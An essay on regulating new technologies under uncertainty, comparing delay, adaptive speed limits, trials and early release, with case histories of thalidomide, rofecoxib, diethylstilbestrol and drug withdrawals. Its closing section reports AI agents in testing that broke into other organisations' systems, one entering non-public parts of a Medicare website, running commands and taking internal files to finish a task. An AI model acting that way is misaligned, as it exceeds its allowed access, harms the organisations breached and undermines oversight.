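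In this model, private firms adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would need to know a lot about the damage in each. A uniform tax would slow adoption without making the most dangerous sectors adopt last. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until a set date and leaving the others free to choose. A government could try this with only a rough idea of where the worst damage would occur.

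### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Regulators usually know less about a technology than the firm developing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this in *Technology Speed Limits*, where the firm learns both as time passes and as it scales the technology up. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm may gain more than its fair share from a good technology, or suffer less than everyone else from a bad one, so it is willing to take risks that society would refuse.

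One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator caps the scale of the technology, and it raises the cap when its own information justifies it. The firm pays nothing while it stays below the cap, and may not exceed it. The regulator chooses the cap by working out how fast it would proceed if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows.

The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's, so it judges each policy by the worst result that any combination of the two could produce. The paper's first theorem is that no policy in the model, including taxes and fixed ceilings, does better on this test than the adaptive speed limit.

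If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no policy can give society more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself, which is therefore an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee. If the firm has private information, it still cannot go faster than the cap, but it may choose to go slower in case bad news arrives. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so anything that makes it hold back is also a good reason for society to hold back. On average, the firm's caution can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

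A tax without a cap lacks this protection. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a case they call weak optimism. If a technology's harms are rare but extreme, each month without harm makes the firm slightly more confident, and it may always be just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would prefer to stop. In the worst case, the loss to society is unlimited under such a tax, whereas a hard cap stops the firm however confident it has become.

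A regulator may announce a strict policy and then find, once the technology has grown, that carrying it out no longer makes sense. A firm that expects this can ignore the announcement. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem addresses this problem. It shows that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. This result is useful for the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma.

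Both theorems assume irreversibility rather than show that AI, or any other technology, is irreversible. In the model, the scale of the technology can rise or stay the same, but never fall. Koh and Sanguanmoo gave their reason in the earlier paper: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". That is a fair description of knowledge, but the scale in the later model can also mean how widely people use a technology, and use can fall. The developer of a hosted model can cut off its users while still knowing how to build the model. If a regulator could order such a cutback with little loss, it could let the firm go faster to begin with. The speed limit might still be a good policy then, but the theorems do not cover cases where the scale can fall.

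Holding back can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that safety research or new laws may make a dangerous technology safe over time, but no faster, and perhaps more slowly, when it operates on a large scale. The speed limit keeps both of its properties in the extended model. This adds to the case for delay, provided that people use the time to do the research or pass the laws.

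Koh and Sanguanmoo are cautious about applying their results. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from scaling. But a good outcome doesn't prove that waiting would have been a mistake. In the two-period example the company is right to wait, even though four times out of five it will discover that it held back a benign technology. The economists leave open where to set a speed limit, who should decide and how anyone would enforce it.

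### What people lose by waiting

Sunstein's main objection is that holding a technology back also causes irreversible losses. Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every loss is irreversible. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and if a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can have the oil when it would otherwise have arrived. A rule against irreversible harm therefore gives no guidance if it applies to every loss, and applying it only to the losses from going ahead prejudges whether to hold back.

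This is a serious objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, but less so to quasi-option value, because the two-period sum already includes the benefits that the company permanently gives up in period one, and waiting is still worth more. The example assumes, however, that a delay causes no further loss after it ends. That holds for the Alaskan oil, which can still be used later, but a patient who dies while regulators consider a drug gains nothing from its eventual approval. If waiting also caused a lasting loss of 2, the recovered share needed for release would fall from two thirds to one third. With a lasting loss of more than 4, the company should release the technology even if no recall were possible.

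Precautions can be hard to undo as well. The OECD cites fishing fleets as an example of single-use investment. A country that builds specialised equipment to replace a suspect technology may be unable to convert it to another use if the suspicion proves false. On climate change, Sunstein notes that some people wanted to do more research before spending heavily on cutting emissions. He replies that it may be better to "act, then learn", because greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Preserving options may thus mean spending money now in one case and holding a product back in another.

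Sunstein supports precaution in some cases. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he argues that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. He distinguishes this from the moral argument that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from a loss of money, so compensation doesn't really replace them. The moral argument affects how people should think about a choice, but it doesn't tell them which option to take, because a death from a harmful drug and a death from the late approval of a good one are both losses of this kind.

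Defenders of precaution reply that the risks of going ahead and of holding back are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* compares drilling offshore oil wells with saving enough energy to make some of them unnecessary. Drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible damage, whereas the campaign group sees no appreciable risk in saving energy. This reply is strongest when people have a good substitute, and weaker for a drug that treats an otherwise untreatable disease. Holding back is also usually easier to reverse, because a government can approve a safe product the next year but may be unable to retrieve a dangerous one it has already released.

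Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that supporters of caution and of innovation can agree on much about AI. In their weak forms, both principles require governments to consider the losses from wrongly blocking a technology as well as those from wrongly allowing it. This is sound advice, but it assumes that someone can estimate those losses and their probabilities.

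When nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, some writers turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has run an argument for applying maximin to AI where regulation would reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe. In the two-period example, the worst result is a loss of 60 from permanent release and zero from waiting, so maximin favours waiting, even if the chance of harm is one in a billion. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein accepts that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities to outcomes, perhaps including those of AI, but sees serious problems with maximin as a response.

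Narrowing down the probability of harm could change the decision. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which experts' and forecasters' estimates of AI's extreme risks differed by a factor of about 100 between the lower and upper quartiles. In the example, cutting the chance of harm by that factor, from 20% to 0.2%, would make permanent release worth almost 20 and waiting worth about 10. Two people could therefore accept the argument for quasi-option value and still disagree about whether to hold the technology back.

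## The case for releasing early and correcting mistakes

Supporters of early release doubt that people can learn much about a technology's harms while hardly anyone uses it. They also think societies are better at recovering from surprises than at predicting them.

### Recovering from harm instead of predicting it

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means trying to prevent a harm, for instance by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers and learn from them. His example of resilience, in the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, was a drug industry that can create new medicines for new diseases.

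Wildavsky thought resilience was a worse strategy than prevention only when a regulator could meet strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". A regulator who cannot meet them all may spend heavily on preventing the wrong thing and have less left when something else goes wrong. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky recommend building up resources that suit many purposes, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and organisational capacity. For example, a good hospital can treat people injured by a product that did not exist when the hospital opened.

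Advocates of early release believe that rich societies became safer largely because they allowed constant trial and error. The American death rate fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003. Advocates also cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace. These figures support the claim that wealth and safety go together, but they are much weaker evidence that releasing products early causes either, since clean water, vaccination and safety regulation spread over the same century.

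Wildavsky's warnings about the side effects of precaution are more convincing. Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*, a summary of his work, describes his concern that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. Wildavsky and Nichols's *Nuclear Power Regulation* points out that a nuclear plant's separate safety systems can interfere with one another, so adding more may make the plant less safe. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), Wildavsky denied that the serious reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year had refuted his view. He thought people should expect mistakes and accidents because risk is part of life.

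Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, defends permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free by default to try new technologies and that governments should deal with problems as they arise. In a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he complains that scholars who want to control technologies earlier rarely explain exactly what they would do. He expects people to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before.

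Thierer reads the Collingridge dilemma as an implicit argument for pre-emptive control, which is how many later writers have used it. But Collingridge, like Thierer, expected people to learn from mistakes. He wanted them to check beforehand that they could reverse a decision without too much difficulty. Thierer relies instead on people adapting afterwards, which can take a long time, as it did with lead paint.

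### Early release as a policy for AI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable systems and uses its experience with each to prepare for the next. It had already released an early model, GPT-2, in stages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI's long-term risks may be hard to imagine or model, but that the only way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes the remark as an example of how uncertain even developers are.

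The argument assumes that testing before release misses important faults and that small steps keep each surprise manageable. There is good evidence for the first claim. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, collects several cases. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to have them.

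The claim about small steps is harder to support because it holds only if each new system is similar enough to the last for the experience to carry over. A company that earns money from each release also has a financial reason to believe that the systems are similar enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor think society has more time to correct mistakes than the speed of AI research suggests. New methods have to become products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption tends to be slowest where errors are most dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because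 developers could expand each round of testing on real roads only as far as safety allowed.

Governments can also add controls after an accident. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, new rules halted trading during sudden falls. Automated trading probably played a part in the crash. But several of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are precautionary, such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU's strict requirements for high-risk AI. Their case for correcting mistakes later therefore relies partly on regulators who hold products back.

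*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that slow early effects do not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. This is logically correct, but past adoption is still some guide to how quickly a hospital or a bank can reorganise itself. It is a much poorer guide to what a single person can do with a model.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They rely on resilience for that instead. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. But defenders used them too, with better access to the systems being tested, and software became more secure. Governments could guard against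 biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

They prefer this to restricting who can obtain powerful models, which they call nonproliferation. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly. A cheaper way of training models could make those restrictions useless, leaving a society that had relied on them with few other defences.

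Kapoor and Narayanan concede that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They also admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is a serious weakness in the case for early release, because a developer can publish a model long before a small hospital can improve its defences. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan advises governments to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", but promoting diffusion is much easier than improving resilience.

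### Gans's case for speed

Joshua Gans made the argument for early release precise in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He was responding to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that people can learn about a technology before anyone uses it. Gans calls this lab learning. In his own model, people learn only through use, so they learn nothing during a delay.

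A planner chooses how much of society adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. If AI is harmful, it also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner does not know whether AI is harmful, but if it is, the chance of finding out during period one equals the share of society using it. The planner therefore learns nothing without some adoption and is certain to learn the truth if everyone adopts. If half of society adopts and no harm appears, a planner who started with a 20% chance of harm should lower that estimate to about 11%.

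Suppose the planner can fully reverse adoption. If everyone adopts in period one, the planner learns the truth and continues in period two only if AI is harmless. Counting both periods equally, this is better than never adopting when:

chance of harm < 2*b* ÷ (*b* + *d*)

The corresponding formula in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where his calculation requires a plus. In the two-period example from the case for waiting, *b* is 10 and *d* is 40, so a harmful technology causes a net loss of 30. The planner should adopt if the chance of harm is below 40%. Without the prospect of learning, the limit would be *b* ÷ *d*, or 25%. A planner who puts the chance at 30% should therefore adopt, accepting an expected loss in period one to find out whether the technology is worth keeping.

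If nobody can reverse adoption, the planner has to weigh this lesson against the risk of being stuck with a harmful technology. With a 20% chance of harm and the same figures, the best course is for two thirds of society to adopt in period one and the rest to follow if no harm appears. Gans compares each case with one in which the planner cannot learn at all:

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
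|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt faster | Optimists go slower, pessimists may go faster |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists go slower, pessimists do not change |

An optimist here would adopt a technology based on its average outcomes alone, and a pessimist would not. Being able to reverse adoption strengthens the case for moving quickly, because people can then act on what they learn.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same after release, but less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. A test might show that generative AI makes school assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the new kinds of personal teaching that develop later. Another might pass a social media algorithm whose wider effects on behaviour appear only after release. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*,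 a summary of Gans's work, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it.

Many real faults don't show up in the laboratory but can be found before full adoption. A trial in a few hospitals, for example, could have exposed the problem with the sepsis tool. In Gans's model, full adoption is best when it can be reversed, because learning is strictly proportional to use. A trial on 1% of society therefore has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm. Gans was more cautious in a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which recommended small-scale experiments and reforms that make AI adoption easier to reverse.

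He also considers how governments could make correction work. They could fund alternatives to the dominant kind of AI, so that people have something to switch to if it proves harmful. They could also invest in limiting the damage, for instance through better cybersecurity. In the model, limiting the damage makes it less valuable to adopt AI quickly in order to learn about it, because there is less harm to avoid. The kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want would therefore partly substitute for early mass adoption.

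### A trial before the decision

In Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage policy, the regulator first decides whether a developer may release a model to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After a limited test, the regulator either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

In their model, unlike Gans's, the first users teach the regulator more than later ones:

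chance of learning = (users in the trial ÷ users needed for certainty)^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5 and certainty requires a million users, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing information, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. When the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, the regulator should therefore start with a trial instead of a ban, provided the trial has no large fixed cost. The trial should be larger if the information is likely to greatly improve the later decision, and smaller if each extra user adds a lot of expected harm. When the expected benefit already exceeds the expected harm, the regulator should allow full release at once.

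A developer acting alone would run too large a trial and release too many harmful models because it bears only part of the harm. Making the developer pay for the damage would solve this if it agreed with the regulator about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and goes ahead anyway. A tax in advance could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would exaggerate their worries to lower the tax. A limit on the number of users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

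Financial regulators already use a similar method. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026. They see the project as a trial to learn about risks before wider release. A developer may choose to start small in this way, but if the trial is voluntary, the developer judges the results.

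Their treatment of irreversible release is too pessimistic about trials. They represent it by giving the future no weight, so any information from a trial is worthless and the regulator can only allow or forbid release based on the initial averages. But the results of a small trial can prevent a much larger release, even if nobody can recall the copies used in the trial.

### How large the first release should be

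The two-period example can include a trial. There is again an 80% chance of gaining 10 in each period and a 20% chance of losing 30. The company now releases the technology to a share of its users, *s*, in period one, and suppose that even a tiny trial reveals the truth. The trial brings an average of 2*s* in period one. In period two the company releases a benign technology to everyone, which is worth 8 on average, or recalls the trial copies of a harmful one. With *r* as the recovered share, the total is:

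trial = 2*s* + 8 − 6*s*(1 − *r*) = 8 + *s*(6*r* − 4)

If *r* is below two thirds, every extra user lowers the total, so the company should run the smallest trial that still reveals the truth. With no recall, a trial on 1% of users is worth 7.96 and full release only 4. If *r* is above two thirds, full release is best. When *r* is 90%, full release is worth 9.4 and the 1% trial just over 8.

The result changes if the harm shows only at full scale. The company then learns nothing from small trials or from waiting, and postponing release to period two is worth only 2. Releasing now is worth 4 + 6*r*, which is more than 2 even if no recall is possible. But if the loss is 50 instead of 30, releasing now is worth −4 + 10*r*. Never releasing is worth zero, so releasing now is better only if *r* is greater than 0.4.

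| When the truth comes out | Best choice if the loss is 30 | Best choice if the loss is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| With time, even without use | Wait, unless *r* is above two thirds | Wait |
| In a trial of any size | Smallest trial, unless *r* is above two thirds | Smallest trial |
| Only at full scale | Release now | Release now if *r* is above 0.4, otherwise never |

Two people can agree on how likely harm is, how large the losses would be and how well a recall would work, and still reach opposite conclusions about early release because they disagree about how the harm would be discovered.

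### Harms that take years to appear

Rare harms are easier to notice when a product has more users. A reaction that affects one person in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 500. Having more users helps much less when a harm is slow to develop. If a product injures people only after ten years of use, releasing it to a million people instead of a thousand injures a thousand times as many, and the injuries still take ten years to appear. Gans's argument for speed doesn't cover this case, because in his model any harm that wider use can reveal appears by the end of the first period.

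Guerreiro and colleagues partly allow for harms that a trial misses. In their model, the effects during a trial can differ from the long-run effects. If enough uncertainty remains after the trial, the regulator should order withdrawal even when the trial found little harm. In the two-period example, suppose a very small trial detects a harmful technology only half the time. If releasing a harmful technology causes a loss of 30, the trial is worth about 5, instead of the 8 it would be worth if it always detected harm. If the loss is 100, the company should not release the technology even when the trial finds no harm.

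Supporters of early release can reply that years of laboratory testing may also miss a slow harm. This is often true, but it is a better argument for following a small first group of users for a long time than for expanding quickly. Wildavsky would add that a richer society can treat more of the people who are hurt, though this helps only if their injuries are treatable.

### Harms that appear only at full scale

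Gans's approach is most persuasive for harms such as the replacement of workers or the spread of misinformation. A trial in one company may show that a model can do an accountant's job, but not what happens to wages when every company uses it.

Full-scale use also makes a technology hard to remove. By the time the effect on wages is clear, companies may have dismissed their accountants and students may have stopped training to replace them. The recovered share could then be well below the 0.4 needed to justify release when the loss is 50. Releasing early therefore does not escape the Collingridge dilemma.

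Narayanan and Kapoor answer that adoption takes decades, so people will see the effects building up before the technology is everywhere. Another answer is that if one country adopts a technology fully, others can observe the results while they still have a choice. Gans notes that too few countries may experiment, because each would like to benefit from the lesson without taking the risk. Learning from other countries also works only for harms that stay mostly within borders.

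### Errors too large to correct

Wildavsky accepted that trial and error works only if someone survives the error. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) says that if a situation were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The summary in *Economic Policy* likewise presents Gans's dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman as one about risks that do not threaten human existence.

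A trial gives limited protection against a very large loss. If the loss in the two-period example is 1,000, even a trial that does no harm has to catch a harmful technology more than 96% of the time before a clean result justifies release. The trial itself may also be dangerous. The formula for *s* assumes that a trial on 1% of users causes 1% of the harm. That is reasonable for a faulty sepsis tool but not for a model that could help one user make a biological weapon, because the harm then depends more on who the users are than on how many there are.

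Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that restrictions cannot keep such capabilities out of circulation for more than a few months, so governments should focus on defences. If they are right about how short the delay would be, the case for an indefinite ban is weaker. But a few months may still be valuable if defenders use them to repair the systems an attacker would target, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that giving defenders more time could shift the advantage to them.

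## Whether harm is noticed in time when nobody can explain the product

In the two-period examples, everyone finds out by a fixed date whether the technology is harmful. Real products have no such date, so somebody has to notice that people are getting hurt and connect the injuries to the product, usually without knowing how it works. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from medicine, where doctors have prescribed many drugs whose effects nobody could explain, and governments have kept records of the ones they later removed from the market.

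### Thalidomide

On 2 October 1957 the German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide over the counter as a sleeping drug called Contergan. As Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape recount in *Unlocking a dark past* (2018), the company had been looking for an antibiotic. The compound did not work against bacteria, but it put about 60% of treated patients to sleep. It did not put mice or rats to sleep, and they survived very large doses, which Grünenthal took as a sign of safety. Pregnant women took the drug for nausea as well as for sleep.

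Rats and mice were also unsuitable for revealing thalidomide's danger to unborn children. Researchers have given mice 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without producing the typical defects, while 0.5 milligrams per kilogram can harm a human embryo, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*. Rabbits, chickens and zebrafish do develop defects. Nobody yet knew how thalidomide acts, so a company could not use that knowledge to choose a suitable species.

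The first harm doctors noticed from thalidomide was nerve damage. By the end of 1960, doctors in Britain were reporting numbness and tingling in the hands and feet of long-term users. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the FDA, asked for more evidence that it was safe and never approved it. The United States therefore largely escaped the birth defects, which nobody had connected to the drug when she asked for that evidence.

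In 1961, Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked thalidomide to birth defects. Each had seen several babies with missing or severely shortened limbs, a condition so rare that most doctors never see a case, and found that the mothers had taken the drug early in pregnancy. Lenz warned the manufacturer, Grünenthal, in mid-November, and the company withdrew thalidomide in Germany before the end of the month. It stayed on sale in some countries into 1962. Doctors in more than 46 countries reported over 10,000 affected babies, according to *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family*.

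Thalidomide does its damage during a few weeks early in pregnancy, about eight months before birth, and nobody could have noticed the defects until the child was born. Women who took the last tablets sold in Germany gave birth in the summer of 1962, and even a perfect recall in November 1961 would have come too late for many of their children.

Researchers needed decades to explain what the two doctors had seen. One theory blamed oxidative stress, a harmful build-up of reactive molecules, and another held that the drug stops blood vessels from growing properly in the limbs. *Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* points out that neither theory identified the molecule that thalidomide acts on. In 2010 Hiroshi Handa and his colleagues found that it is cereblon, a protein in the machinery that cells use to tag unwanted proteins for destruction. Thalidomide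 attaches to cereblon and changes which proteins the machinery tags. In 2018 Donovan and colleagues showed that this makes cells destroy SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form normal limbs. People born with a faulty SALL4 gene can have very similar defects. The loss of SALL4 may be only part of the explanation, since *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* notes that nobody has conclusively shown that it causes all the damage.

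A regulator who insisted on knowing the drug's target before acting would have left thalidomide on sale for another 49 years.

Doctors began using thalidomide again soon after the ban because it relieves a complication of leprosy. It later became one of the main drugs against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The FDA approved it for leprosy in 1998, on condition that women taking it used contraception and had regular pregnancy tests. Regulators wrote those rules 12 years before researchers discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects by binding to a protein called cereblon. To write them, they needed to know only who was at risk. The controls do not always work, and some babies are still born with these defects in developing countries where doctors use the drug against leprosy.

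Knowing how thalidomide works has so far helped more with the benefits than with the harm. In *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*, Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa (2020) describe two related drugs that stop myeloma from growing by acting through cereblon to destroy proteins in the cancer cells. They add that using these drugs safely still requires a better understanding of the side effects.

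### Rofecoxib and diethylstilbestrol

The American company Merck sold rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes and probably injured many more people than thalidomide did, yet for years most doctors saw nothing unusual. Many users were older people, who often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

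A drug's harm is harder to notice when the injury it causes is already common. Suppose a drug injures one in 1,000 users each year, causing five extra injuries among 5,000 users. If the injury normally affects one person in 100,000 each year, doctors would expect one case among these users every 20 years, and five in a single year would alarm anyone who knew of them. If it normally affects one person in 100, doctors would expect 50 cases and see about 55, well within the usual yearly variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a one-year trial, researchers would need about 160,000 people taking the drug and another 160,000 not taking it.

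Rofecoxib's effect was larger than this, and trials detected it, but one was hard to interpret. In 2000 a trial found about four times as many heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective. A later trial, meant to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, compared it with a placebo. By 2004, 46 of about 1,300 patients taking rofecoxib had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 among the same number taking the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

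Researchers had described a plausible mechanism for harm before rofecoxib went on sale. Painkillers of this type reduce the body's supply of prostacyclin, a substance that helps to prevent blood clots. The drug still reached the market, and it stayed there after the trial of 2000. By contrast, Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in Germany within two weeks of Lenz's warning, although nobody could explain how it harmed babies.

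Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, harmed children whose mothers took it while pregnant. Doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriages, and many continued after a 1953 trial found that it didn't work. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston reported on eight patients, most of them teenagers, with a type of vaginal cancer that was very rare in young women. Seven of the eight mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy women born at about the same time in the same hospitals. That same year, the FDA warned doctors against using the drug in pregnancy.

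| Drug | Injury | Usual time before it appeared | Comparison that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Missing or shortened limbs, otherwise very rare | About eight months | Doctors' knowledge of how rare the defect normally was |
| Rofecoxib | Heart attacks and strokes, common in older people | Months or years | Patients taking a dummy pill |
| Diethylstilbestrol | A cancer otherwise almost unknown in young women | Around 15 to 20 years | Mothers of women without the cancer |

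People notice a harm more easily when the injury is rare or distinctive, when it follows soon after use, and when those affected can say which product they used. They also need to know how often the same injury occurs in similar people who did not use the product. Patients could usually name all three drugs, or their doctors had a record. The cancer was so unusual that a comparison of 40 families was enough to link it to diethylstilbestrol, but by then doctors had been prescribing the drug to pregnant women for more than two decades. Studies have since linked it to infertility and a higher risk of breast cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Both problems are common, and researchers would probably have taken much longer to connect them to the drug if the rare cancer had not drawn attention to these daughters.

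### The record of 462 withdrawals

Three famous drugs cannot show how long it usually takes to notice a harm. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and textbooks for drugs withdrawn between 1950 and 2014. They found 644 and made several exclusions, including herbal products, non-prescription products and those that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, they looked for the year of launch, the first published report of the harm and the first withdrawal in any country.

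| Interval | Median, all 462 drugs | Median, drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

For a quarter of the 462 drugs, at least 15 years passed between the first report and the first withdrawal. If a drug injured people at a steady rate, was first reported after four years and was withdrawn three years later, more than half of the harm would happen before anyone published a warning.

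The first withdrawal often protected people in only one country. Regulators or manufacturers withdrew 179 of the drugs (39%) in a single country and 43 (9%) worldwide. Onakpoya and colleagues did not know where each drug had been approved, so some of the 179 may never have been sold widely. A regulator can also reasonably keep a drug that others withdraw if its country has no good substitute. But withdrawals were significantly less common in Africa than on other continents, and the researchers link this to weak regulators and poor monitoring there.

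Case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to one or a few patients, were the best available evidence for 330 of the withdrawals (71%). Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 33 (7%), and for 56 (12%) the best evidence was reasoning about the drug's mechanism. Regulators have often acted on quite weak evidence, and will have removed some useful drugs by mistake. In 1983 the American maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it during a wave of lawsuits over birth defects. Later studies found no such effect, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

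Onakpoya and colleagues found that reports of harm appeared sooner for more recent drugs, which they attribute mainly to better monitoring. Better monitoring may be part of the reason, but their method would produce a similar trend even if nobody had become quicker at noticing harm. Their list of withdrawn drugs ended in 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within nine years, whereas a drug launched in 1955 could be included if it was withdrawn within almost 60. They also found that earlier reports did not lead to faster withdrawals. They suggest that regulators still find it hard to establish whether a drug caused an injury, and do not act consistently on reports.

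A list of withdrawals leaves out every harm that nobody noticed. If a drug raised the rate of heart attacks by 5% for 40 years and no one ran a large enough trial, it would not be among the 462 withdrawn drugs. Doctors and patients also fail to report many of the reactions they suspect. Fewer than 2% of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 have been withdrawn, which could mean that nearly all the rest are acceptably safe or that some of their harms look like ordinary illness. The median delays therefore describe the harms that were easiest to find, so the typical delay for all harms must be longer.

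### Two break-ins by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by acting on a computer, such as by running commands or opening web pages. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into the systems of two other organisations. The models were experimental and had no customers, so the cases are limited evidence about products on sale, but investigators have dated most of the steps in how people discovered the break-ins.

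One agent was assigned to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it could not get the figures in the normal way, it got into non-public parts of a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones, according to OpenAI's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

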